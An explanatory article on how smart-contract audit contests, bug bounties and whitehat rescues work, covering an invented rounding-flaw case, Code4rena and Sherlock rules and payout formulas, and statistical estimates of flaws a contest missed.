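# Audit contests, bug bounties and whitehat rescues as adversarial assurance

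## Smart contracts and the ways of checking them

Owners of blockchain software use audit contests, bug bounties and whitehat rescues to get outsiders to attack it before thieves do. In an audit contest, many people compete for a prize pool by reporting flaws within a set time. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for valid reports of flaws, usually in software already in use. A whitehat finds or uses a flaw to protect the owner of the assets. In a whitehat rescue, the whitehat takes the assets out of a vulnerable program before a thief can, then returns them. Adversarial assurance is confidence in a system that comes from paid attempts to break it.

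### What a smart contract is, and why its flaws cost so much

A blockchain is a shared ledger, with a copy kept on each of many independent computers. A smart contract is a program stored on that ledger that holds and moves assets according to its own rules. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a guide on the Ethereum blockchain's website, compares it to a vending machine: the buyer chooses a product and pays, and the machine checks the payment and releases the product without a shopkeeper. Smart contracts are used to lend money, exchange currencies and pay out insurance. A protocol is a set of contracts that offers one service, together with the team that runs it.

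The code and the balances are public because every computer on the network has to be able to run the program and reach the same result. The network needs only the compiled form, but most teams also publish the readable source. Snake Charmers' *A Developer's Guide to Ethereum, Pt. 3* says they do this because people who move real money through a contract need to be able to check what it does, although most of them never look.

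Transactions are also hard to reverse. A bank can cancel a fraudulent transfer because it keeps the ledger, but no single party keeps a blockchain's ledger. Undoing a theft means persuading the operators of most of the network's computers to adopt a changed history or changed rules. After a large theft in November 2025, the Berachain network halted and changed its rules to recover funds, according to the security vendor Secure Blink, but victims cannot count on this. *Smart contract security*, another Ethereum guide, describes stolen assets as mostly irrecoverable and deployed code as usually impossible to patch.

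Teams can prepare for trouble by keeping balances in one contract and the replaceable logic in another, or by building in an emergency stop. A team that has done neither has few options. White's *Assume it's cooked* describes a warning from Ethereum Foundation researchers that a piece of cryptography used by Tornado Cash, a privacy service holding about $491 million, was no longer safe. Nobody can change the Tornado Cash contracts, so the foundation could only advise users to withdraw their money over the following weeks.

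An exploit is the use of a flaw to take assets or break a guarantee, or the code that does so. A smart contract holds money itself and anyone may call it, so an attacker can use a flaw to take the money directly. In most other software, an attacker who breaks in still has to find something to sell. Because a contract's code and balances are public, an attacker can copy them to a private machine and rehearse the theft until it works before sending the real transaction.

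On November 3, 2025, an attacker took $128.64 million from Balancer, a currency exchange made of smart contracts, across six networks in under 30 minutes, according to Check Point Research. Most of the exploitation happened while the attacker's own contract was starting up, when its opening code made more than 65 tiny trades, each compounding a rounding error. Smaller thefts are routine. *Kava Lend Exploit Drains $3.8M Through Dormant BUSD Market* (Jones, 2026) reports one from November 2026 in which a nearly empty lending market produced vastly inflated collateral. *PoCo* (Andersson, Hobbelhagen and colleagues, 2026) puts the total lost to exploits at about $15 billion as of October 2025.

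### Where the platforms came from

Paying strangers to find flaws is older than blockchains. In 1983 Hunter & Ready, a Silicon Valley startup, offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its operating system, according to *Bounties Mount for Bugs* in Communications of the ACM. Luta Security begins its history of bug bounties with Netscape's $500 bounty in 1995 and finds little change until Google offered $1,337 per security bug in 2010. From 2012 companies could have the platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd run their bounties, and the US Department of Defense did so in 2016.

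Immunefi opened a bounty platform for smart contracts on December 9, 2020. Code4rena followed with audit contests, a format that its owner dates to 2021 and claims as its own invention. In *Code4rena will run audit contests for free*, Tong argues that a contest resembles real attack conditions more closely than an audit does, and that its cost and duration are fixed, unlike a bounty's. According to Code4rena, the early contests had 5 to 12 competitors. One early customer was Sherlock, a company launched in 2021 to sell financial coverage against exploits. Its $80,000 contest began that July (Code4rena, *We think protecting user funds is still a massively under-explored problem*). Sherlock opened its own contests on August 29, 2022. Its announcement (Sherlock, 2022) credited Code4rena as the pioneer but complained that Code4rena's contests included no review of fixes and no guarantee of time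 spent. Sherlock offered a hybrid in which one lead auditor earns a guaranteed fee and everyone else competes for a pool. Code4rena has since announced that it will close, according to AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena's 'wardens'*.

### One flaw, from audit to rescue

In an invented lending contract, depositors put tokens in and earn interest, and borrowers leave collateral and take tokens out. The contract records each deposit in whole thousandths of a token, rounded down, although tokens can be divided much more finely. The flaw is that when a depositor withdraws, the contract pays the exact amount requested but subtracts only the amount rounded down to a whole thousandth from the record. A depositor can therefore withdraw 0.0009 of a token without changing the record.

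At launch the contract will accept only a token worth one dollar, so the trick will earn nine hundredths of a cent per withdrawal, which is less than the transaction fee.

The team begins with a private audit, a review of the code by a small hired group for a fixed fee. The fee covers the auditors' time, so they earn the same however many flaws they find. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (2019) gives a sense of the scale at the time: 23 audits by the security firm Trail of Bits took one to twelve person-weeks, with a median of four, and produced a median of ten findings each. (A finding is one distinct valid flaw, however many people reported it.) The specimen report in Trail of Bits' *Every part of the report does a job* covers ten person-weeks by four engineers. It grades each finding for severity (what could happen) and difficulty (how hard the flaw is to reach),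 and ends with a second check, on the fixes. In the invented case, an auditor notices the rounding, cannot find a way to profit from it and grades it Low. The team has more urgent repairs to make and leaves it alone.

An audit contest comes next, before launch. Chainlink, whose services feed outside data to smart contracts, followed this order in November 2022, with several private audits and then a two-week contest with a pool of more than $120,000. On Code4rena, the project puts up the pool and competitors usually have one to three weeks to send in reports. A judge then decides which reports are valid and how severe each flaw is before anyone is paid. A competitor with no valid reports earns nothing, but one whose report is a duplicate, meaning someone else reported the same flaw, still gets a share under most formulas. In the invented contest, three people report the rounding. The judge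 finds that the loss is smaller than the fee needed to cause it and agrees with the auditor, so the three earn almost nothing.

After the contract goes live, the team posts a bug bounty. The bounty has no closing date, and the team pays no rewards until it receives a valid report. Usually only the first person to report a flaw is paid. Contests and bounties can run at the same time. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) ran a contest through Sherlock on an upgrade to Ethereum itself while offering a standing bounty of up to $250,000 for flaws elsewhere in the system.

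Six months later the team lets depositors use a second token, backed by bitcoin and worth, say, $100,000, but doesn't change the withdrawal code. The same 0.0009 of a token is now worth $90. An attacker with a recorded deposit of $100 can write a program that makes 200 such withdrawals in one transaction and takes $18,000. A whitehat who reported the flaw now could expect the top reward after triage, in which the team reproduces the flaw, checks that the report is valid and new, and grades it.

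Suppose a thief sees the flaw first. Emptying a pool of 100 bitcoin-backed tokens would take about 556 transactions, and several fit into each block of the ledger. Partway through, a whitehat watching the chain recognizes the pattern, copies the method and, if the whitehat's transactions get ahead of the thief's, pulls out what is left. The whitehat is paid afterwards, usually with a share of the money returned, and the payment is more secure if the team published terms beforehand. Some teams make a similar offer to the thief. When an attacker took about $2.23 million from the lending and exchange network Hydration, the team paused the network and offered 10% for the return of the assets (White, *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*).

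The repair that the auditor could have insisted on at the start was to round withdrawals up instead of down.

### An invariant and its proof

The auditor and the judge both considered whether anyone could profit from the rounding, and at the time no one could. Another way to check the contract is to write down what must always be true of it and then check whether the code can ever make that false.

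A specification states precisely what a program must and must not do. Much of it usually consists of invariants. Certora (2022), which sells a tool for checking invariants, describes one as "a rule that should never be broken". One invariant for the lending contract is that recorded deposits (D) never exceed the tokens it holds (H) plus the tokens borrowers owe it (L), or D ≤ H + L.

A deposit raises H by the full amount and D by no more than that. A loan moves tokens from H to L and a repayment moves them back, so neither changes H + L. A withdrawal of x lowers H by x and lowers D by x after rounding. If D and H + L were equal beforehand, the rule still holds only if the rounded figure is at least x. Rounding up guarantees this, but rounding down breaks the rule at the first withdrawal of 0.0009. This is true of both a one-dollar token and a bitcoin-backed one, so the check doesn't require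 predicting token prices.

Ordinary testing could easily miss this bug, since a developer who tries withdrawals of 1, 5 and 250 tokens sees correct results every time. Formal verification mathematically proves that a program meets a written specification in every case covered by a mathematical model of the program's behavior. As *Formal verification of smart contracts* explains, some tools use symbols where a test would use specific numbers, so they can analyze a withdrawal of x tokens for any x. The tool then looks for a starting state and a value of x for which the invariant holds before the operation and fails after it. If it finds them, the developer has a concrete failing case to examine. If it can show that no operation has such a case, and the invariant holds when the contract is first created, then the invariant holds after any sequence of operations. In an example from Certora, the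 rule for an exchange called Trident was that a pool's funds and the shares in that pool must both be zero or both be above zero. The company's prover found a way to violate this rule before the contract went live.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who commission reviews tend to treat three different statements as the same: that the review found no flaw, that it would probably have found a flaw if one existed, and that no flaw of this kind exists.

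The statement "no flaw was found" may mean little, because it describes the result of a review and can be true even of code that nobody read. Balancer, for example, had eleven audits before the theft of November 2025, by Secure Blink's count. But Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) point out that OpenZeppelin's audits covered versions that predated the flaw. So did the first of several by Trail of Bits. That firm reports in *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) that its auditors did find a rounding problem in October 2021, in the way one type of pool used a shared mathematics library. They could not tell whether anyone could exploit it, and marked it "undetermined severity". In September 2022 they reviewed the type of pool that the attacker later drained, but the library was explicitly out of scope. Trail of Bits now says that the thief used the same vulnerability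 it had reported in 2021.

The stronger claim that "a flaw would probably have been found" needs evidence of who looked, at which version, for how long, and how often such people catch such flaws. An invented example shows how much the catch rate matters. Suppose 50 of 100 similar contracts contain a serious accounting flaw. A review that catches 60% of these flaws passes 70 contracts, of which 20 (29%) are flawed. A review that catches 90% passes 55, of which 5 (9%) are flawed. If the reviewers never open the relevant file, half of the contracts that pass are flawed. "No accounting flaws found" would be accurate in the report on every contract that passes. Sherlock tells customers that the outcomes of a review are "probabilistic" and limits its results to the scope and version reviewed. The audit firm ChainSecurity likewise warns that audits are "time-boxed and cannot uncover all vulnerabilities".

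Adding reviewers helps, particularly when they differ from one another. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied 35 bounty programs on HackerOne and found that each researcher could expect to find only a few bugs in a given program, but that the total grew more than proportionally with the number of researchers. The rate of discovery fell with time t after a program's launch, roughly as 1/t^0.4, partly because researchers left for newer programs. A year with few reports may therefore mean that the code is sound, or that the researchers able to break it are working on other programs. The same ambiguity surely applies to smart contracts, though the exponent may not, because the data come from ordinary software companies.

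"No flaw of this kind exists" is a claim about the code itself, and supporting it requires a proof. That proof rules out only the kind of flaw it covers. In the Hydration theft, the attacker forged a price update so that the system valued a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars, then borrowed against it. The same attack on the invented lending contract would not violate D ≤ H + L, because the stolen tokens would move from H to L as a loan that nobody will repay. A second invariant, that every loan stays below the value of its collateral, would not prevent the attack by itself, because the contract would calculate that value from the forged price.

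## Running an audit contest

In the lending example, three competitors reported the rounding flaw, and the team launched with it anyway. The judge had graded it Low, as platforms such as Code4rena normally did for tiny rounding losses. What a contest achieves depends largely on choices the team makes before competitors start reading the code.

Code4rena and Sherlock both published their rules in detail. When Code4rena announced its closure on May 13, 2026, it promised to finish the contests already running, according to ThreatCluster's *Immunefi Takes Over Code4rena's Clients After Platform Shutdown*. Sherlock now lists its contests as replaced by Audit Engine, an AI-based review. Teams that run contests elsewhere still go through the same steps.

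### Freezing the code and writing the scope

All competitors have to read the same code, so the team freezes one version of it. Sherlock wanted that version and the final list of contracts to review about 72 hours before the start. Code4rena asked for all code and documentation two business days ahead, and paid a scout $500 per contest to check the package for size, outside libraries and calls to other contracts. For its private audits, Sherlock also expected a full set of passing tests covering more than 80% of the code. The same standard makes sense for a contest, where a hundred people may otherwise lose time to the same setup problem.

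A team that is still adding features in the last week before a contest isn't ready. Sherlock offered such teams the choice to postpone, to extend the contest at a new price, or to go ahead on a "best-efforts basis" that could make the team ineligible for loss coverage. Postponing is usually the right choice, because if the team rewrites the code after the contest, the review is poor evidence about the code it deploys, as with the Balancer audits that predated the flaw.

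The scope document lists the contracts under review, the networks and tokens they will use, and the people with special powers over them. Where the team leaves something out, the platform's defaults apply. Sherlock and Code4rena both assumed that administrators act honestly and competently, and both excluded tokens with unusual behavior unless the team had listed them. Sherlock rejected flaws that would appear only after a future change the team hadn't mentioned, while Code4rena let a competitor argue that the change was likely.

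The lending contract's second token was a future change of this kind. A team that expects to accept a bitcoin-backed token within the year should list the token, so that competitors can value the rounding flaw at $90 per withdrawal rather than a fraction of a cent.

Sherlock also asked each team which properties must hold even if breaking them seems harmless. A report showing how to break a listed property could earn a Medium whatever its impact, provided the result didn't offend common sense. If the lending team had added one line to the scope document listing D ≤ H + L, the three reports of the rounding flaw could have counted as a Medium, and the team would have had a much stronger reason to fix it before launch.

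The team also lists known issues, mostly findings from earlier audits that it has decided not to fix, so that it doesn't pay for them again. Under Code4rena's *Judging criteria*, a competitor could still earn an award for an old flaw that the team had confirmed and should have repaired by then, or for a new and more serious way to exploit a known flaw. Code4rena also ran V12, an AI tool built by its owner Zellic, on the code in every contest. It published the results, usually within two days of the start, and treated every issue in them as known.

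A vague entry in the list of known issues can rule out reports of serious flaws. "Small rounding errors may occur" would have given the lending team grounds to refuse any report of its worst flaw. If competitors keep asking whether something is in scope, the document needs a public correction before the contest closes.

### Setting the pool and the duration

Code4rena advised each team on a pool size, and a team could add money to attract more competitors. Tong's *Choosing an Audit Competition* matches a $60,000 pool to roughly 3,000 lines of code, or about $20 a line. Actual pools vary widely. Sherlock's *Contests*, a listing from April 2026, includes pools of $13,500 for a tool that shows users in readable text what they are signing, $365,000 for a new version of the lending protocol Aave, and $550,000 for upcoming features of the XRP Ledger blockchain. The 2025 contest for Ethereum's Fusaka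 upgrade had a $2 million pool.

zkSync, a network built on top of Ethereum, put $1.1 million of a $5 million security budget into a Code4rena contest. One competitor, xuwinnie, won more than $500,000 of it, then a record, according to Len (2024), in *On The Limitations of Audit Competitions*. Almost half of the pool therefore went to one person, so the size of a pool is a poor guide to how many people did useful work.

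Sherlock's guidance allowed about six days of contest per 1,000 lines of code: 3 days for 500 lines, 12 for 2,000 and 38 for 6,000. Len found that four contests running at the same time on one platform in 2024 averaged 5,342 lines and lasted two or three weeks. Sherlock's guidance gives about 32 days for 5,000 lines, so by that standard the competitors had roughly half the time they needed.

Competitors also have little reason to report early if the last day pays as well as the first. Code4rena warned that heavy traffic could slow its form in the final minutes. The Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka $2,000,000 Audit Contest!* (2025) announced double points for valid findings in the first week and 1.5 times the points in the second. Sherlock set aside 3% of payouts for the first person to report each finding. Early reports give the team and the judge more time, but a large bonus also favors flaws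 that are quick to find. In the Fusaka contest, a flaw that took three weeks to understand earned half as many points as an equally serious one found in the first week.

### Pools that the team can get back

Under Code4rena's standard terms, the team got 96% of the pool back if nobody found a High- or Medium-severity issue. The other 4% went to the three best reports on minor issues, and the judge's fee was separate. Tong explains that teams could also choose a tiered or an unconditional pool. The tiered pool returned part of the money if there were no Highs, and all of it if there were no Mediums either. Unconditional pools were popular around 2022.

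The refund moves risk from the team to the reviewers. Suppose the team gets back 96% of a $100,000 pool if no one finds a serious flaw. If the competitors think there is a 90% chance that someone will find one, they can expect $4,000 + 0.9 × $96,000 = $90,400 in total. If earlier audits have removed most of the flaws and the chance is 30%, they can expect $32,800 for reading the same amount of code, so strong reviewers who have a choice will go elsewhere.

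Conditional pools therefore discourage participants most when the code is already in good condition. A team that gets its $96,000 back can't easily tell whether the code was sound or too few capable people took part. Tong accepts that conditional pools reduce turnout and says Code4rena used to advise against them, but that they are now more or less standard in the industry.

A team can compensate by offering more. At a 30% chance of a serious finding, a refundable pool has to be about $305,000 to give reviewers the same expected pay as an unconditional $100,000. Before 2025, if a contest produced no serious findings, Code4rena often divided the main pool among reviewers who had submitted satisfactory reports on minor flaws. That protected turnout but could make those reports very expensive. In one of the platform's sample calculations, the best one earned $18,341.61.

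Refunds also give the team a financial interest in the judge's decisions. If a contest produces a single Medium, downgrading it to Low saves the team $96,000. Code4rena's judges were independent, though the team could comment on reports throughout. A team that disputes every serious report in a conditional contest may have good technical reasons, but it also has a financial one, so the judge should explain each downgrade in writing.

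### Taking in reports

On Code4rena, competitors submitted each High- or Medium-severity finding separately and combined all minor findings in one report. Most contests on Ethereum-style contracts required a runnable proof of concept, code that carries out the attack on a test copy of the contract. Submission limits depended on accuracy, the proportion of a person's past High and Medium reports that were valid. According to Code4rena, someone with no record or an accuracy below 20% could send one report per contest, or two after an identity check. There was no limit for people with a verified identity and an accuracy of at least 40%.

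The team has to answer questions throughout the contest. A lead developer told Len that replying to Code4rena's competitors took most of the working day for the first two weeks of a contest. Answers can also leak information. Code4rena kept question threads private by default and warned teams to check for hints before opening one to everyone.

Fixing flaws during the contest causes a similar problem, because a public repair shows the other competitors where to look. Code4rena's *Awarding* makes an exception for High-severity flaws in contracts that already hold money, since the money could be lost while the team waits. The team could repair such a flaw at once, but only people who had reported it with a working proof before the repair became visible could share the award.

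Many invalid reports are an obvious sign of trouble, but a lack of reports is worse. Code4rena's dashboard let the team filter reports by file. If a file that handles deposits has attracted no reports or questions by the halfway point, the code may be excellent, or nobody may have opened it. The team still has time to extend the contest or ask a private auditor to read the file.

### Judging and appeals

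The judge grades the reports and decides which of them describe the same flaw. At Code4rena, reports were duplicates if one reasonable fix would resolve them all. In the lending contract, one person might report that repeated small withdrawals drain the pool, and another that the last depositor can't get paid because the contract's records show more tokens than it holds. Rounding up fixes both, so they are one finding. Code4rena's judge graded a finding by the most serious impact anyone demonstrated, and could give weaker duplicates 25%, 50% or 75% of the credit. Sherlock gave every accepted duplicate the highest grade in the group, but required each one to identify the cause, an impact of at least Medium and a path to that impact.

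Severity grades aren't comparable across platforms. Sherlock's criteria for a High were a direct loss of more than 1% and more than $10, without extensive outside conditions. From February 2025 it ignored how likely the attack was, while Code4rena took likelihood into account. The same flaw could be a High on one platform and a Medium on the other, which is one reason Tong warns against comparing counts of findings. Tong also describes a sales presentation that credited a $60,000 contest with 248 High findings. In a contest of that size, that would mean one High for every 12 lines of code, so the count almost certainly included duplicates.

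Judging takes longer than many teams expect. For a contest with 500 reports, Sherlock's schedule allowed five days for a crowd of paid judges to vote, three for a lead judge to settle the disputed reports, one for appeals and at least two for final decisions.

Both platforms discouraged frivolous appeals. Code4rena allowed 48 hours for appeals and no new evidence. From January 2026 it accepted comments from anyone with a verified identity who had sent at least one report, with a limit that depended on their accuracy. Sherlock allowed 24 hours and permanently deducted a few points from the appellant's judging score. These limits save the judge's time, but they make it harder for a newcomer to correct a mistake. A wrong rejection denies the competitor an award and leaves the flaw in the team's code, so an engineer on the team should read the rejected reports that came with a working proof.

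### Fixing the flaws and checking the fixes

After the judging, the team decides what to repair. Sherlock's *How it Works for Protocols* gives it 72 hours to do so and asks for a separate code change for each fix, so that a reviewer can compare each repair with the flaw it addresses. A repair is new code that no competitor has read, so it also needs review. At Sherlock, the lead reviewer checked the fixes if the work took a day or less, and larger changes went to a new contest lasting three days to three weeks. Code4rena ran small private contests to check fixes, sometimes open only to the highest-ranked competitors from the original contest.

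Problems at this stage usually come from haste, such as when the team mixes fixes with new features or has promised to launch a week after the contest. Sherlock told its customers to expect two to three weeks between the end of a contest and launch, or as little as three days if participants found nothing.

The team may also accept a risk and leave a flaw in place, but it should then record why the flaw is harmless. If the lending team had written "harmless while every token is worth about a dollar", whoever added the bitcoin-backed token would have had a reason to recheck the rounding.

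### How Code4rena divided the pool

Code4rena divided the pool for serious findings among participants in proportion to their shares. A high-severity finding reported by n people was worth 10 × 0.85^(n−1) shares, and a medium-severity one was worth 3 × 0.85^(n−1). The n people split these shares equally. Code4rena said the formula was mainly meant to reward unique findings and resist fake identities, and secondarily to encourage people to form teams.

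Suppose three people report the same High. The finding is worth 10 × 0.85² = 7.225 shares, or about 2.408 each. The judge chooses one of the three reports for publication, and its author gets 30% more, or 3.131 shares. This bonus is added to the original shares, so the total rises to 7.9475. In Code4rena's example of this case, one share is worth about $332, so the author of the published report receives $1,040 and the other two receive $800 each.

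A lone finder automatically gets the bonus and so has 13 shares. A rare finding can pay far more than a common one. In another of the platform's examples, a $5,000 pool covers two high-severity findings. The only person to find one of them gets $4,798.84. Nineteen reports share the other, and those with full credit but no bonus earn $17.05 each. Two further prizes, each worth 10% of the pool for serious findings, went to the competitors with the best scores for rare findings and for findings overall.

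### Whether fake identities pay

Code4rena counted several reports of one flaw from the same account as a single report, so a cheat had to open a second account to claim more than one portion. The factor of 0.85 was meant to make this unprofitable, and it did if nobody else had found the flaw. Before the bonus, one account would get 10 shares, while two accounts would get 8.5 between them.

With one honest rival the result is different. A single account gets half of 8.5 shares, which is 4.25. Two accounts get two-thirds of 7.225, or 4.82, while the rival drops from 4.25 to 2.41. The more honest rivals there are, the larger the proportional gain:

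| Honest rivals | Shares with one account | Shares with two accounts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 8.50 | −15% |
| 1 | 4.25 | 4.82 | +13% |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.07 | +28% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 1.08 | +46% |

With r honest rivals, a second account multiplies the cheat's shares by 0.85 × 2(r + 1)/(r + 2), which is below 1 only when r is zero. If two rivals both use a second account, each gets 3.07 shares, less than the 4.25 they would have had if both had stayed honest. But if one gave up the second account while the other kept theirs, the one who gave it up would get only 2.41.

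A cheat usually doesn't know whether there is a rival. If there is at most one, and ignoring the publication bonus, a second account pays on average only when the chance of a rival is above about 73%. With the bonus, a lone finder who uses two accounts gets 9.775 shares instead of 13, and the break-even chance rises to about 89% if the judge is equally likely to publish any of the reports. That should be enough to deter cheating on a subtle flaw, but not on an obvious one that the finder can expect others to report, although fewer shares are at stake there.

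These figures assume that the value of a share stays the same, which is roughly true when a contest has many serious findings. If the duplicated flaw is the only serious finding, a lone finder collects the whole pool for serious findings with either one account or two, so the penalty disappears. If one rival also reports the flaw, using a second account raises the cheat's portion from half to two-thirds.

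The formula therefore mainly protects findings that nobody else makes. For common findings, the platform has to make sure that no two paid accounts belong to the same person before it calculates the awards. Code4rena's checks fell short. It collected tax information from everyone it paid, but used it only for tax reporting and sanctions checks and had no access to the names in its daily work. Code4rena's *Awarding process* adds an identity check for contests from March 23, 2026, but only for people with lifetime earnings of $1,000 or more. The second account in the $332-a-share illustration would earn $800, so a cheat could collect the money and abandon the account.

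Even a perfect identity check can't stop two real people from sharing a finding and reporting it separately. If one other contestant also reported it, the pair would get 4.82 shares between them, against 4.25 as a registered team, which undercuts the aim of encouraging teams. Judges at Code4rena rejected direct copies, but friends can write two different descriptions of the same flaw. The customer pays the same total either way, but a finding that seems to have three independent discoverers may have only two, which distorts estimates of how many flaws the contest missed.

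### Sherlock's lead reviewer, rankings and coverage

Sherlock used a similar formula, with 5 shares for a High, 1 for a Medium and a factor of 0.9 instead of 0.85. It protected less well against fake accounts. If one honest rival reported the same High, a cheat who submitted it again from a second account raised their total from 2.25 shares to 2.70, a gain of 20%.

The main difference was the lead reviewer's guaranteed fee, which came on top of any prize money. Sherlock's *Lead Senior Watson Selection Process* ("Watson" is its name for a competitor) sets the fee at $7,500 to $12,500 a week, depending on rank. Candidates needed at least 28 days of past contests and a minimum score, and the job went to the highest-ranked volunteer. Sherlock held back a quarter of the fee until after the review of the fixes. A lead who finished outside the top ten lost that quarter, and Sherlock used it to hire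 someone who had found more of the flaws. The customer could count on at least one experienced reviewer, however many others took part.

The ranking behind this choice used results from a person's last 70 contest days, with longer contests counting for more. The points available in each contest depended on the strength of the competitors, so winning against weak opponents earned less. But Sherlock's *Contest Points* lets anyone except the lead exclude a contest from the ranking at any time before it ends. This rule was meant to be fair to people who turned out to be busy. It also allowed a competitor who had found little by the last day to leave the result out, so the rankings probably overrate some people.

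To limit invalid reports, Sherlock withheld payment until an account had at least two valid reports and at least 20% of its reports were valid. This rule replaced fines. It stops people from opening a new account for every guess, but a fake account can still qualify by repeating two of its owner's valid findings.

Sherlock could also cover part of a customer's losses from a later exploit. When it opened its contests in 2022, it offered up to $10 million of coverage on every audit and presented this as proof that its interests matched the customer's. The argument has some force, because a platform that pays for missed flaws has a reason to look harder for them. By 2026, coverage was optional, and Sherlock warned that it was not insurance and that a stated limit didn't guarantee the money would be available. A customer should find out who decides claims and whether anyone has set aside money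 to pay them. It should also plan to make only security fixes between the review and launch, because other changes can require another review.

### Runtime Verification's criticisms

Len wrote the critique of contests in August 2024 for Runtime Verification, a company that sells audits and formal verification. The five main platforms had ten contests open at the time. Len argues that someone like xuwinnie couldn't study all ten properly, so some might attract only junior reviewers, who would have a few weeks to find vulnerabilities that experienced thieves could look for indefinitely.

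Len also thinks the prizes encourage superficial coverage. Competitors look for the kinds of High flaw they know best and move on to the next contest, and nobody may read the parts of the code that seem unlikely to contain one. Minor flaws that many people report can pay less than $1 each. Len advises spending at most half of the initial security budget on contest prizes, and a smaller share on large projects. Under this plan, an audit firm reviews the design and prepares the scope before the contest, then returns afterward to help with the repairs and do a final audit. Len works for an audit firm, and the plan would send at least half of the budget to such firms.

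Tong, who replies from Code4rena's side in *Why We Acquired Code4rena*, has similar interests because Zellic also sells private audits. Tong argues that private auditors have limited time and must concentrate on catastrophic failures, while a contest brings in enough people to cover everything else. Previously unknown competitors sometimes outperform established auditors. Private auditors can also tell competitors where to look and help answer their questions, which should reduce the burden on developers that Len describes. Tong and Len agree that a private audit should come before a contest.

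The available figures on turnout support Len's concern. Tong describes a platform that advertised 573 participants in a $1.2 million contest, of whom only 58 had submitted a valid finding. These figures don't measure how experienced the 58 were. Tong recommends that customers ask how many people submitted valid High or Medium findings in past contests, and which other contests will run at the same time as theirs.

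The complaint about tiny payouts is weaker. By 2026 Code4rena paid only for the three best bundles of minor flaws, so it no longer paid less than a dollar for a common Low. A common High could still earn very little ($17.05 in the platform's illustration), but the nineteenth report of a flaw is worth almost nothing to the customer. Low pay hurts the customer only if it drives away beginners who would have found something rarer in a later contest.

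Len and Tong disagree most directly about whether competitors read the dull parts of the code, and neither offers measurements. The award formula gives competitors reasons both to read neglected files and to skip them. A lone High in a neglected file pays as much as one anywhere else, and fewer people are competing for it. But a competitor who reads a file with no serious flaw earns nothing for the time, or at best a place among the three winners of the small pool for minor findings. A private auditor's fee doesn't depend on what is in the file, so a team that needs someone to read all of the code should require that in the private auditor's contract.

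## Estimating what a contest missed

When a contest ends, the team has a list of findings and the names of the people who reported each one. The length of the list is a poor guide to how many bugs remain, since a long list can come from weak code or from strong reviewers. Ethereum's Fusaka contest drew 366 reports and produced 101 valid issues, according to *SPECA* (2026), a paper on auditing with AI. But SPECA's *Reproducing RQ1*, a guide to repeating the paper's experiment, counts only 15 issues graded High, Medium or Low, five of them High. The grading was strict, since a High had to affect more than a third of the network. The organizers could accurately have reported 101 issues, or seven if they counted only those graded High or Medium.

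The number of entrants can mislead in the same way. *Shuttle* (2026) describes a contest that ended in November 2026, in which 896 people submitted reports for a $50,000 pool, or about $56 each. Together they found 72 High- or Medium-severity flaws, but no single entrant found more than six of the eight Highs. The team needs to know how many entrants had found serious flaws before, and how many people found each flaw this time.

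The project should also compare the code it plans to deploy with the frozen version, and list every contract, setting and outside service that the scope left out, because no estimate based on the contest applies to those.

### What duplicates reveal

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals they can't all catch. *The Undiscovered* (Geer 2015) explains their method with a pond of frogs. A biologist catches 41 frogs, marks and releases them, and a week later catches 62, of which six have marks. About a tenth of the second catch is marked, so the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population. Using the exact fraction, 6/62, gives an estimate of 41 × 62 / 6, or about 424 frogs. An adjustment for small samples lowers it to 377. Geer proposed using the method to estimate the number of software flaws, with several independent reviews in place of repeated catches.

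A duplicate report in a contest is like a marked frog caught again in a population survey. If a hundred people keep reporting the same few flaws, there are probably not many others of that kind. But if almost every finding has only one reporter, another hundred people would probably find more.

The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a lower-bound estimate of the number of flaws that nobody reported. The estimate is f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of findings that exactly one person reported and f₂ is the number that exactly two people reported. Suppose a contest produced 20 findings, of which eight had one reporter, five had two, and seven had three or more. The formula gives 8²/(2 × 5) = 6.4 unreported flaws, for a total of about 26.

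The formula comes from a simple model in which competitors work independently and a given flaw attracts λ reports on average. Under the Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts of rare independent events, the chance of no report is e^(−λ), of one report λe^(−λ), and of two reports λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding these chances over all the flaws gives the expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂, the numbers of flaws reported zero, one and two times. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these expected values satisfy f₁² ≤ f₀ × 2f₂. Dividing by 2f₂ gives the estimate, f₁²/(2f₂).

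The two sides are equal only if every flaw is equally easy to find. In the example, that would imply an average of 2f₂/f₁ = 1.25 reports per flaw and only about three flaws with three or more reporters, but there were seven. Some flaws were probably much easier to find than others, so the estimate of 6.4 missed flaws is likely too low.

The estimate is also imprecise. A standard 95% interval for the example runs from about 1 to 30 unseen flaws. A version for small samples, f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), gives 4.7 and still works when f₂ is zero. The team can reasonably conclude that another contest would find something, but not that six flaws remain.

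### Where the assumptions fail

Competitors don't work independently. Many run the same tools and have studied the same past reports, so they notice the same flaws. This creates duplicates without anyone reading more of the code, and lowers the estimate. Fake accounts and friends who share findings do the same. The judge's decisions about which reports describe one flaw matter too:

| Change to the example | Findings with one reporter | Findings with two reporters | Estimated unseen |
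|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 | 6.4 |
| Three lone findings gain a second reporter | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| The judge merges two lone findings into one | 6 | 6 | 3.0 |
| The judge splits a two-person finding into two | 10 | 4 | 12.5 |

Prizes can push the estimate up or down. An award formula that favors rare findings draws some people away from crowded files, which reduces duplicates and raises the estimate. Teams also reduce duplicates. Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues (2021) interviewed the top five teams in a hacking competition for *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* and found that they divided the work by specialty. In an audit contest, a team like that would submit one report per flaw, however many members had seen it. Low prizes for minor flaws lead people to leave some unreported, so it makes sense to run the calculation on Highs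 and Mediums only.

Flaws that are very hard to find are a more serious problem. Suppose a contract contains ten flaws, and each competitor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding each one. With 200 competitors, there is an 82% chance that nobody reports any of the ten. In that case f₁, f₂ and the estimate are the same as they would be if those flaws didn't exist.

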